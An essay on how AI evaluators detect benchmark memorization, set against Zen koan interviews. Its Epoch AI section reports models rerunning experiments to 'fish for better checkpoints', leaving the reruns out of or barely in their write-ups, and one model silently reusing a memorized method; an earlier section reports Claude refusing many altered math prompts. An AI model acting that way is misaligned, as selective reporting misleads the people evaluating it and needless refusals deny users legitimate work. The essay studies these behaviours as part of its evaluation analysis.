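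Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the new problems were harder. They showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and paid them to find the odd one out. People succeeded 21.83 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. In fifteen minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. Two models trained only on text from before GSM8K, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, did about equally well on both sets. The human results are better evidence, because these old models are so weak at arithmetic that their scores might not have differed even if one set were harder.

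The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored almost the same on both. The two sets aren't paired, so McNemar's test doesn't apply. For a model that gets about 80 percent right, chance alone could produce a gap of roughly 3 points in either direction, so a gap of 8 points is convincing evidence of a real difference, but a gap of 1 or 2 is uninformative.

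Memorization seems to explain part of the gap. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K test text tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was loose (Zhang and colleagues report a squared rank correlation of 0.36). Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues' small models could only reproduce memorized answers.

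A model can show no gap even if the questions leaked into its training data. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that this model, the largest in the family, could solve the problems whether or not it had seen them, so the leak would have added almost nothing to its score.

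A matched set can stop being new to models, just as the original did. Scale AI kept GSM1k private, but it had to send the problems over the internet to test commercial models, and it promised to publish the set by June 2025 at the latest.

### New numbers and new stories

GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced soon after GSM1k, turned GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. An evaluator can fill in the blanks many times with different values and see how much a model's accuracy varies. In the original experiments, accuracy often dropped when only the numbers changed. Many people took this as a sign that models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

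In 2026 Singh and colleagues tested newer models on these templates and on GSM-Plus, an older collection of problems changed in various ways. They also made their own rewrites, called SEM, which give a problem a new story but keep its calculation and answer. A problem about the spread of a plague might become one about a rumor. They tested 14 configurations, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 with two amounts of reasoning each. The table gives the drops from GSM8K scores in points, using the higher amount of reasoning for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

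| Version of GSM8K | Average drop | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased | 1.17 | 0.07 | 2.26 |
| New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | 2.36 | 1.28 | 5.20 |
| New story, same answer (SEM) | 4.02 | 2.59 | 4.47 |
| Mixed changes (GSM-Plus) | 5.37 | 3.83 | 6.50 |
| GSM-Symbolic with a new story | 8.28 | 7.60 | 11.80 |
| GSM-Plus with a new story | 13.53 | 9.09 | 18.40 |

Singh and colleagues present the results as evidence that benchmark scores overstate ability, partly because of memorization. The pattern doesn't fit memorization very well. If a model had memorized the answers, its score should drop most when the numbers change, because those answers are then wrong. On average, the models' scores dropped more when the story changed, which leaves the old answer correct. A new story might keep a model from recognizing the problem, but then it would have to work out the answer, as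 it would with new numbers.

The team's selection of rewrites probably accounts for some of the drop. Three other models, including GPT-4o, tried each rewrite first. If at least one of them failed, the team kept the rewrite as long as it differed enough from the original and from the other rewrites. If all three succeeded, the wording also had to fall within a narrow range of similarity to the original. This process favors difficult rewrites, and the original problems did not go through it. With the strictest version of the filter, which removed every rewrite that all three models had solved, the average drop was about 28 percent.

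The team also found reasons for the failures that have little to do with memory. Models made mistakes when a percentage replaced the original amount and when prices mixed dollars and cents. Rewording helped in some cases. For example, one original problem asks what a man earned in April without saying whether to count four weeks or thirty days, and models did better on a version that specified four weeks.

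Singh and colleagues also rewrote questions from three other benchmarks. Scores fell by about 5 percent on a reasoning benchmark from 2022, hardly at all on one from mid-2024, and not at all on one from November 2025. If rewriting always made questions harder, scores on the newest benchmark should have fallen too. This supports their view that exposure affects scores, although the three benchmarks test different skills, and some may be easier to rewrite without adding difficulty.

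*MemoReason* (2026) makes this kind of comparison within a single experiment. Its questions are about documents in which the researchers replaced the people, places or other entities with fictitious ones. For some questions the replacement changes the answer, and for others it doesn't. When the answer changed, all nine models did significantly worse, by around 10 percent on questions that required inference. When it stayed the same, the results ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 1.5. If the invented names had only made the documents harder to read, scores should have fallen about equally on both groups of questions. Knowledge from training seems to have interfered with the models' reading. But that knowledge could have come from any text about the real entities, so the result isn't evidence of a leaked benchmark.

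The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 fixed alterations to the text of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Open-weight models lost up to 54 percent of their accuracy on average, and up to 100 percent on some alterations. The leading commercial models were largely unaffected, except for Claude, which refused to answer many of the altered prompts. A refusal lowers the score as much as a wrong answer does, but it doesn't show whether the model has memorized the problem.

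### Code

Programming benchmarks are harder to vary because each task is tied to a real project, so some evaluators collect new tasks instead. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) lists two successors of SWE-bench that use recent repairs for this reason, SWE-bench Live and SWE-rebench. It notes that such collections must trade coverage against recency. The number of suitable repairs from the past few months is limited.

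An evaluator can also compare familiar and unfamiliar projects. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which models recalled the paths of files in SWE-bench up to 76 percent of the time, compared with up to 53 percent for files outside it. The difference suggests greater familiarity with the SWE-bench projects, but those projects are popular, and a model could have learned their layout without having seen the benchmark.

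SWE Atlas, a newer benchmark, includes tasks in which a model reorganizes existing code, and programmers have already published a solution to each one. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared the models' successful solutions with the published ones and found no sign of word-for-word recall. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-5.4 scored 0.08 and 0.14 on two measures of similarity, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.11 and 0.18. Claude Opus 4.6, run with the same software as Opus 4.7, scored 0.51 and 0.68. The researchers consider even this well short of memorization. They may be right, but such a large difference between two versions of the same model needs an explanation. Even when similarity is low, a model may have remembered the general approach and written its own code.

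For Opus 4.7, Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for problems that the model seemed to have memorized, and left those problems out of its headline scores. The resulting scores are similar in kind to the second score that Ganhotra recommends, and they too are useful only if the remaining problems are as difficult as the ones removed.

Repairing a benchmark, unlike varying its questions, doesn't test for memorization. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and stopped models from looking up solutions during the test. The best systems now solve almost every task. But the projects and their original fixes are older than the models, and the paper acknowledges that its rules can't prevent memorization during training. The near-perfect scores could reflect excellent programming, good memory or both, and telling which would require new tasks of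 the same difficulty.

Scores can also fall because marking has become stricter. TEA-Bench-BR cites an earlier project that added 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The questions hadn't changed, but success rates fell by up to 28.9 percent because the old tests had let faulty programs through.

### Medicine

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took away the answer that a model might have memorized, much as Gutei took away the boy's finger. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the American medical licensing exam, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions.

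All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 63 correct answers to 57, a drop of 8.8 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 55 to 29, a drop of 38.2 points. Bedi and colleagues used McNemar's test and report that even the smaller drop was statistically significant. That result depends on how many answers changed in each direction, not just on the net loss of six. If DeepSeek-R1 lost six correct answers and gained none, χ² is 6.0 and *p* is about 0.014, but if it lost ten and gained four, χ² is 2.6 and *p* is about 0.11. Readers can't check the significance of a drop when a study reports only the two accuracies.

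The alteration changes the task, although Bedi and colleagues argue that the medical reasoning is the same in both versions and that a model that reasons should do equally well. A model can answer the original by picking the best option without being certain about the rest, but in the altered version it has to be sure that every other option is wrong, including some that may be partly right. A model may also have learned to avoid options of this type. The experiment had no human test-takers and no newly written questions for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from memorization. All six models are old by the standards of late 2026.

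*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and removed all the answer options. Average accuracy on 2,576 questions from three medical benchmarks fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent. Every model's drop was significant by McNemar's test. The two largest drops, 40.0 and 37.6 points, were in models that Google had specialized for medicine.

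The drop is hard to interpret as a sign of memorization because the questions are the same and only their format has changed. A model that could answer 76.4 percent of them without guessing, and guessed the rest from four options, would score 82.3 percent, so losing the chance to guess would account for about 6 of the 31 points. The options also show what sort of answer the examiner wants and let a model eliminate wrong answers. Doctors would probably do worse without them too.

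The same researchers tested for memorization more directly by showing each model only the options and asking it to reconstruct the question. The best models succeeded for about a quarter of the questions. In the ordinary multiple-choice test, models were on average 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct. Some of that difference may arise because easy questions are also easier to guess from their options. Every model gave most of its correct answers on questions it couldn't reconstruct. A failed reconstruction doesn't prove that a model has never seen a question, but these results make it unlikely that the scores depend mainly on recall.

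### Problems nobody had solved

Variants and matched sets still resemble questions that a model may have seen. An open problem in mathematics has no published solution for a model to memorize. In 1946 Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture that month and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

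By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped to settle the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns functions that use polynomials to map points in space to other points. The conjecture says that another set of polynomials can undo such a function if a certain determinant, which measures how the function stretches space, is the same nonzero number everywhere. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

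A leaked answer key cannot explain these results, so they are evidence against the view that language models only repeat stored answers. The models must have learned a great deal from earlier mathematics, including methods and partial results, as mathematicians do.

Answers can also be checked more independently than in Zen. When Hakuin invented "one hand", only he could judge the replies, and his successors could judge them only after passing the koan themselves. A mathematician can verify a counterexample that they could not have found.

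A solved open problem is poor evidence of routine reliability, however. It doesn't show how often the same model would misread a shopping problem about Priya's change. To estimate how often a model succeeds, an evaluator also has to count its failures. A model that solved two open problems out of two would have the same two proofs to show as one that solved two out of 2,000. Mathematicians can easily discard a failed proof, but a hospital that asks a model 2,000 ordinary questions needs nearly all the answers to be right the first time.

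Each problem also works only once as a test of this kind. Any model trained after July 2026 may have the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in its training data.

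## Live questioning

Zen teachers after Hakuin mostly kept using inherited koans, although other people already knew the answers, and relied on questioning each student alone and in person. AI evaluators have looked for similar protection against leaked benchmarks. Some ask about events that happened after the model's training, some keep their questions private, and some have an expert question the model in conversation.

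### The private interview

In the daily private interviews, nearly all of a student's early responses fail. *Koan Zen from the Inside* (Shore, 1996) describes students trying affirmation and denial, speech and silence, movement and stillness. The teacher rejects each attempt by ringing a handbell, which also calls in the next student. Sometimes he adds a word of advice or a sharp remark.

Stricter monasteries hold at least two interviews a day for most of the year, according to *Capping-Phrase Practice in Japanese Rinzai Zen*. Hori (1994), in *Teaching and Learning in the Rinzai Zen Monastery*, writes that monks usually start to penetrate their first koan within six months of arriving. Six months at one interview a day is about 180 interviews on the same question.

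Live questioning takes up a lot of the teacher's time. A teacher who sees each of 20 students seven times a day, as some do in intensive weeks, has 140 interviews, which would take 4 hours and 40 minutes at two minutes each. A Chinese monastic code with a preface dated 1103, which Mohr translates, describes monks waiting their turn to enter the abbot's room. Under its rules, each monk is to say what he has to say and avoid long speeches, because the others are waiting.

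According to Miura and Sasaki's *The Zen Koan* (1965), private interviews became the norm in Japan partly because of a language problem. Few of the Japanese monks who traveled to China to study Zen could speak Chinese when they arrived, but all could write it, so Chinese masters saw them individually and exchanged written questions and answers. When these monks became teachers at home, they kept seeing students one at a time, although teacher and student now shared a language. Privacy helped protect the answers, but this doesn't seem to be why teachers adopted it.

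### What a student can rehearse

In the tenth koan of the *Blue Cliff Record*, the ninth-century Chinese master Muzhou asks a monk where he has come from. The monk shouts, a familiar kind of answer in Zen. Muzhou remarks that the monk has now shouted at him once, and the monk shouts again. Muzhou asks, "After three or four shouts, then what?" The monk has nothing to say, so Muzhou hits him and calls him a phony. The monk had only one response ready, and Muzhou revealed this simply by continuing the conversation until the monk needed another.

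Hakuin told a story of visiting the teacher Shoju Rojin as a young man, proud of his first awakening. Shoju asked him about "Mu", and Hakuin replied that there was no way to touch it with hand or foot. Shoju grabbed his nose, pushed it hard and asked how that was for a touch. Shore warns that Hakuin readily sacrificed accuracy for drama. If the story is true, it shows that an unexpected move can defeat a polished reply even from a student with real insight, so failing this kind of test doesn't prove that a student borrowed the answer.

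Early Chinese masters often questioned monks about whatever was in front of them, for instance while they were picking tea or sitting around a fire. The monk had to respond immediately and could not prepare. Miura and Sasaki consider it a serious weakness of the later system that students could read koans at leisure and hear others discuss their possible meanings. A modern student may know a koan for months before passing it, so only the teacher's next question can still surprise them.

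Because interviews are private, waiting students can't see which responses the teacher accepts. Custom also discourages monks from talking about Zen with each other, but they do it anyway, sometimes for an innocent reason. Shore reports that teachers make some interview remarks in a strange kind of medieval Sino-Japanese, which young monks today don't always understand. The monks then have to ask a senior monk what the teacher said, and it must be easy to go on to ask what the teacher wanted.

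The curriculum makes rehearsal easier. In the Takuju school, students work through the main koan collections in order. The Inzan order looks random but is just as fixed, so when a monk changes Inzan teachers, he only has to name his last koan for the new teacher to know which one comes next. The fixed order saves him from repeating work, but it also lets him find out in advance what he will have to answer. According to Hori, each lineage accepts a single response to a koan as correct, and the monk is under enormous pressure to produce it. Shore counts about 3,000 koans in one Takuju line, including follow-ups. He says teachers have passed down both systems for about seven generations with almost no changes, apart from an occasional update such as replacing a horse with a bus.

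Repeated interviews give the teacher many chances to observe a student, but they also give the student many guesses. If a student has a probability *p* of hitting on the accepted response by luck in any one interview, the chance of doing so at least once in *n* interviews is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 1 percent and a student has 180 interviews, *P* is about 84 percent. Real responses aren't independent guesses, and a teacher can ask follow-up questions before accepting a lucky one. But the student can rule out a response each time the teacher rings the handbell to reject it, so a teacher who checked only for the right gesture would eventually pass a patient student who understood nothing.

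### Secrecy

The accepted answers are hard to keep secret because everyone who passes learns them. Shore explains that after accepting a student's response, the teacher demonstrates the traditional one so that the student can see where their own was weak or unclear. Even a student who solved the koan honestly therefore leaves knowing an answer that others could copy.

Even very discreet people will eventually leak a secret if enough of them know it. Suppose 100 people know a set of answers and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that all 100 keep quiet for ten years is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. A single leak can be enough, as the 1916 answer book showed. Since then, secrecy has been able to protect only what the book left out, including anything teachers have changed or added.

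Hori thinks the published answers prove little about the interviews. He compares the book to a list of answers for a high school algebra course, which won't get a student through a final exam that requires students to show their work. But the book also includes the checking questions, which weakens the comparison. A teacher can still ask questions that aren't in the book, and this may now be the interview's best protection against memorized answers.

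### Public debates and scripted ceremonies

Zen questioning was once much more public. Early Chinese masters lectured from a high seat in the main hall, and monks, lay people and visitors could ask them questions. Miura and Sasaki report that Zen followers always seemed to have stock questions ready for when they had nothing else to ask. But the same master might answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the answers weren't predictable even when the questions were.

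Some later public debates became scripted ceremonies. In the Soto school, a monk serving as head monk for a training period answers questions from the assembly in a ceremony called *hossenshiki*, or "Dharma combat". In Japan, the participants commonly memorize the questions and answers beforehand. The ceremony marks a stage in a priest's career and the participants know its form, so memorizing the lines isn't necessarily cheating. But a memorized performance can't show whether the head monk understands what he is saying.

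Critics have made a similar charge about the private interviews. Shore quotes the translator J. C. Cleary, who wrote that interviews in Japan had become "a form of mummery" in which teachers passed students for giving standardized answers. Shore doesn't know whether Cleary ever practiced with koans in Japan, but he concedes that koan study sometimes degenerates this way. D. T. Suzuki, who had trained with koans, compared the worst of it to the fixed gestures and moves of a fencing class. None of these writers says how many teachers accept recitations. Their criticism shows that one-to-one questioning can become as scripted as a public ceremony, and outsiders would have more trouble noticing.

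### Oral exams for machines

Hori calls a monk who can't answer the checking questions "merely a parrot repeating a set phrase", and Turing likewise uses "parrot fashion" to describe a kind of learner in his remark about oral exams. In Turing's imitation game, a questioner exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to decide which is which. He described the oral exam as the same game with one player left out. The examiner therefore has nobody to compare the candidate with and must know from experience how someone who understands the subject would answer.

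An expert questioning a language model can choose each question based on the last answer, as Muzhou did. This deliberately breaks one condition for a sound benchmark score, that the questions be independent of the model. Suppose a chemist notices that a model is unsure about one type of reaction and asks five more questions about it. The model will probably get a larger share of the chemist's questions wrong than of an ordinary user's. The conversation can show that the model's knowledge of that reaction type is shallow, but it is a poor way to estimate how often the model is right. This bias doesn't matter to a Zen teacher, because he is judging one student and doesn't need an average.

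The evaluator also has the advantage of being able to repeat a question without teaching the model anything, whereas a monk learns from every rejection, as the teacher intends. If the evaluator turns off features that carry information between conversations, the model starts each one with no record of the last. The evaluator can then ask the same question a hundred times and see how much the answers vary.

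Expert conversations are slow, however. Covering 200 topics at half an hour each would take 100 hours per model, or 600 hours for six models. Two experts would also ask different questions, so a low score might reflect a tougher examiner. Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving every model the same opening questions and leaving only the follow-ups to the expert. They can also publish the transcripts, although future models could then be trained on the questions.

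### Questions newer than the model

A model can't have memorized the answer to a question if both appeared only after its training ended. Some evaluators therefore replace their questions regularly, as SWE-bench Live does with recent software repairs. This works only if the evaluator knows when the last round of training ended and stops the model from searching the web during the test.

Replacing the questions makes it harder to follow progress over time. If a model with a true success rate of 80 percent takes two tests of 100 questions each, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 11 points between its scores. With 1,000 questions per test, the figure is about 3.5 points. One set may also be harder than the other. Comparing several models on the same new set avoids most of these problems, but the evaluator has to retest the older models whenever the questions change.

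The research group Epoch AI tried a much larger kind of new question. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI models could invent a method for training AI models. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO in January 2026, too late for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to have seen it. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs), worth thousands of dollars, and cut off its internet access. Each model had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and try to beat a strong existing method by as much as SDPO had.

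New models came out before Epoch finished writing up the results. The training data of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 probably included the SDPO paper, and both models showed signs of having memorized its details.

| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Fable 5 | None | No real improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apparently from training | Highest score, using a partial copy of SDPO, but below the original |
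| Fable 5.1 | Apparently from training | Tried SDPO, then abandoned it; below the original |

Astra's write-up did not mention SDPO, but the model had searched the code it was given for that name. Owen and Bye think that Astra's score came mostly from memorization, though someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that AI had become better at inventing training methods. The test still measured something, because the newer models couldn't match the original result even with the answer in memory. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the paper to read, and it still fell short of that result. A model that knows a research method still has to make it work, whereas a novice who knows the accepted gesture for "one hand" only has to thrust out a hand.

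The target method was less than ten months old when Epoch published these results in October 2026. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified after about eighteen months. Hakuin first mentioned "one hand" in writing in 1749, and answers to the koan appeared in print 167 years later, although some students must have learned them from notebooks long before that.

The test would also have had problems without a leak. Sol's small improvement seems to have come from older methods it had already learned. When old methods supply a useful part of the answer to a new question, the evaluator has to decide how much counts as invention. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. The figure fell to 15 percent after Epoch excluded work outside the task and accounted for the slower training that Sol's method caused.

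Both of the earlier models also repeated nearly identical training runs, so random variation could make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model it was training. If ten runs differ only by normally distributed noise, the best will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A model that reports only its best run benefits from making many attempts, like the student who guesses 180 times. Sol didn't mention the reruns in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing, so Epoch's researchers had to check everything themselves.

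### Private and unpublished questions

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by using unpublished research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes two cases in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, worked on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

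Two failures are a very small sample. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, a system with a 50 percent success rate would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78 percent, and it would take 29 failures in a row to rule out rates above 10 percent. At six days and thousands of dollars each, few evaluators could run that many attempts. The papers also can't be used this way again once they are published.

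An organization's everyday work is another source of questions that are less likely to be on the web. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its combined index of benchmark results. This shows that a high rank on public tests isn't enough to predict success at a particular job. It doesn't show that the two leaders had memorized the benchmarks, because the work may require skills that the benchmarks don't test.

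To test a commercial model, an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the company that runs it, as Scale AI did with its private set of school mathematics problems. The company then has the questions, even if they were never published online. It doesn't receive the answer key, but its staff or a stronger model could work out many of the answers. A promise not to keep or train on the questions helps only if the company honors it. An evaluator can avoid this risk by testing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, but many of the strongest models aren't available in this form. Zen teachers have never had an equivalent option, because their students remember the question after leaving the room.

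Outsiders can't repeat a test whose questions they can't see. They have to trust that the questions were fair, that the evaluator marked the answers correctly and that no model had special access. An evaluator can publish a few sample questions, let an independent group inspect the rest, or release the whole set after retiring it. But other researchers still can't rerun the original test while it is secret, and once the questions are released, new models may have been trained on them.

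### Authors on video

Some human researchers now face a test much like the one Turing had in mind. STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires authors to submit a video in which they explain their paper. The organizers say AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them, and they worry about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but authors must be able to explain what they submit.

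The video should last 20 to 30 minutes, with at least one author visible, and an AI system may not give the presentation. Reviewers still evaluate mainly the paper and don't have to watch the video. But STOC's instructions allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. This rule could catch authors who don't understand their proofs, but it could also penalize those who understand their proofs and explain them badly.

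A recorded talk lacks the most useful part of an oral exam, which is the reviewer's follow-up questions. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organize the presentation, and they can rehearse an explanation until it sounds like their own. Muzhou caught a monk out by asking what came after his shouting, and he couldn't have done that with a recording.

The organizers probably had little choice, because *STOC 2027 Submissions*, the conference's public list, has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Watching a 25-minute video for each paper would take about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 program committee members. Ten minutes of live questions per paper would add another 278 hours, and the committee would have to schedule them for times when the authors were free.

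## Signs of memory in how an answer is produced

In a live interview, the teacher also sees how a student responds, including whether a correct reply comes with joy and whether it comes at once or after a pause. AI evaluators have comparable evidence, such as the probability that a model assigns to each word, and have used it to build several tests for memorization. Zen teachers want an immediate response, but a model that immediately gives the right answer to a problem with several steps may have memorized it.

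### Joy and fluency

Morinaga treated a student's manner as better evidence than the student's words when he said that he was waiting for irrepressible joy and not for an answer. The philosopher Nishida, who felt no special delight at passing "Mu" in 1903, might have failed by that standard. Mohr offers a partial explanation for such differences. He quotes Dahui's teaching that great awakening lies beneath great doubt, and infers that a student's sense of release depends partly on the distress that preceded it. A student who had struggled less might then have a real insight but feel little joy.

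A monk who badly wants to pass can also fake joy, which could mislead the teacher into passing him. But the teacher has usually seen the same monk fail day after day, and may notice if the change is only on the surface. Teachers call the inner state that a response expresses *kyogai*. Mohr explains that the word often refers to a lasting result of training rather than a passing mood, so a teacher who judges by *kyogai* could accept a calm student.

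Fluency is another sign. Mohr writes that Shinjo Sosen (1842–1914) had a breakthrough when he heard a bird singing at dawn. His teacher then asked him a series of checking questions, and his answers were "just flowing". A monk who had rehearsed the eighteen replies in the 1916 answer book might be just as fluent, at least until the teacher asked something else. In Xiling's story, the students' replies lost their sharpness only once Dahui began to probe.

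The tone of a model's answer is much less informative. Developers can train a model to sound delighted or hesitant about almost anything, and an evaluator doesn't have months of daily failed answers to compare it with. The useful evidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to its words and from how its answers change when the evaluator changes the conditions.

### Replying without a pause

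The Rinzai master Takuan Soho (1573–1645) explained the Zen preference for immediate responses in *Record of Immovable Wisdom*, which he wrote for Yagyu Munenori, a sword master close to the shogun, probably in the 1630s. According to the translation in *An Introduction to Takuan's Writings on Zen and Swordsmanship*, he warned that a fighter whose attention stops at his opponent's blade, even for an instant, can be killed. He compared the right response to the sound of a handclap, which follows the clap without a gap.

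Takuan applied the same idea to Zen dialogue. He said that if someone asks about the ultimate meaning of Buddhism, one should reply "before the words are even out of his mouth", and suggested "The plum flowers on the branch" or "The cypress tree in the garden". The second is a famous reply by Zhaozhou, the master of the "Mu" koan, so Takuan was recommending a stock answer. He added that it doesn't matter which phrase one chooses, and that people should revere a mind that doesn't get stuck on things. He considered a reply worthless if the speaker had to think it out first, however fine the words.

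He also called it a mistake to see this as only a matter of speed, because the mind of someone trying to be quick gets stuck on quickness. In testing, a pause can reveal a student who is working out a reply or struggling to remember one. An immediate response is evidence against calculation but not against memorization, because a student who has drilled "The cypress tree in the garden" can say it without pausing.

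A koan in the collection that Wansong published in 1224 shows how little time a master might allow for an answer. The master Fuketsu tells a man named Rohi to say something for him to check. When Rohi tries to speak, Fuketsu hits him with his whisk. A magistrate remarks that people invite disorder if they don't make a decision where they should. Yamada's *Fuketsu's Iron Ox* presents the koan with its verse, which mentions a flash of lightning and a spark of flint, two images that Takuan also uses.

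In *Zen Sand*, Hori describes koan practice as a religious practice first, and denies that people take it up mainly to perfect the spontaneous performance of a skill. A monk may need months to find his response to a first koan, so the teacher isn't measuring how fast he solves it. In the interview room, though, the monk should be able to show his insight immediately, without having to think about it.

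### The Zero-CoT Probe

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it produces, so writing out a chain of thought (CoT) gives it much more computation before it answers. An evaluator can remove this extra computation by making the model answer at once. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test called the Zero-CoT Probe and illustrates it with a school mathematics problem in three versions.

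| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Jack's stack of 6 books is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch. How many pages does each book have on average? | 160 |
| Paraphrase | Maria's pile of 6 volumes is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch. | 160 |
| Reference | Emily's stack of 5 notebooks is 15 inches high, with 90 pages to the inch. | 270 |

Each version requires a multiplication and a division. A model that must answer immediately has to do both without writing anything down, unless it has stored 160 as the answer to this problem. The stored answer may still help when Jack is changed to Maria, but it doesn't help with the version about Emily's notebooks.

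To keep an open-weight model from reasoning, the evaluator writes the start of the model's response, up to the final answer. This isn't possible with the GPT models, so Lan and colleagues instructed them to give only the final answer. The evaluator then compares the model's accuracy on the benchmark with its accuracy on a reference set of unseen questions matched to the benchmark in difficulty.

Lan and colleagues made their reference sets automatically. One model reworded each problem and changed the numbers, keeping them about as large as before. Two other models checked the solution, and the new problem was kept only if both approved. Five students later examined 100 reference problems from each of two benchmarks. They found 99 in each group correct, and judged 93 of one group and 94 of the other as difficult as the originals.

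Without a reference set, an evaluator could mistake good mental arithmetic for memorization. A model that can solve such problems without writing anything down should do about equally well on both sets.

### What the probe found

Lan and colleagues first tried the probe on two small mathematics models whose developers had disclosed training them on the training portions of GSM8K and MATH. This was legitimate training, but it gave the researchers questions the models had certainly seen. For questions the models hadn't seen, they used GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K. The table shows how often the models were right without writing out their reasoning.

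| Model and questions | Originals | Paraphrases | Reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1k | 23.3% | not tested | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1k | 16.0% | not tested | 18.3% |

On MATH, Qwen2.5-Math scored 18 points higher on the originals than on the reference set, and rewording removed only about a third of that advantage. The model had evidently learned to link the meaning of many problems, and not just their exact wording, to their answers. On GSM1k, neither model did significantly better on the originals.

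When Qwen2.5-Math could write out its reasoning, the difference on GSM8K vanished. It solved 95.8 percent of the originals and 96.2 percent of the reference problems. Lan and colleagues conclude that reasoning masks memorization. The figures also show that the memorized answers added almost nothing to the model's ordinary score on this set. The probe is therefore evidence of recall, but to measure how much a leak inflated a score, an evaluator still has to compare results with reasoning switched on.

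The researchers also tested models they had contaminated deliberately. They divided Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems, into two halves and trained Qwen2.5-Math on six paraphrases of each problem in one half. The probe showed a clear gap on the original versions of the paraphrased problems and no significant gap on the other half. This is a better test of evasive contamination than the first experiment, in which the models had trained on the originals and the researchers supplied the paraphrases afterward.

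A developer who knew about the probe could also train on problems with changed numbers. Lan and colleagues tried this with three paraphrases and three renumbered versions of each problem in a mixed set of science and finance questions. The model still scored higher on the originals (39.2 percent) than on the reference set (28.6 percent). Enough renumbered versions might close the gap, but they argue that the model would then have learned how to solve the problem.

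### From a gap to a number

The probe uses the paired test from the discussion of variants to find *p*, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favor of the originals. It then converts *p* into a score. The first step is a Bayes factor, BF, which compares how probable the result is if the model is contaminated with how probable it is if the model is clean. Lan and colleagues use a standard formula for the largest value that the Bayes factor could reasonably have:

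$$\mathrm{BF}=\frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p}\quad\text{for } p\le \frac{1}{e}\approx 0.37$$

For larger values of *p*, BF is 1, which means that the result favors neither explanation. The score, called contamination confidence, is

$$C=\frac{\mathrm{BF}}{\mathrm{BF}+1}$$

If *p* is 0.01, its natural logarithm is about −4.61, so BF is 1 / (2.718 × 0.01 × 4.61), or about 8. The score is then 8/9, or about 0.89. The score is about 0.71 if *p* is 0.05 and about 0.98 if *p* is 0.001. An uninformative result scores 0.5, so a score of 0.55 is very weak evidence.

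A score of 0.89 is an upper limit on the probability that the model is contaminated, because the formula uses the largest plausible Bayes factor. The formula also assumes a 50 percent chance of contamination before the test. If the evaluator had good reason to think that only one model in ten was contaminated, the same result would give a probability of at most 47 percent.

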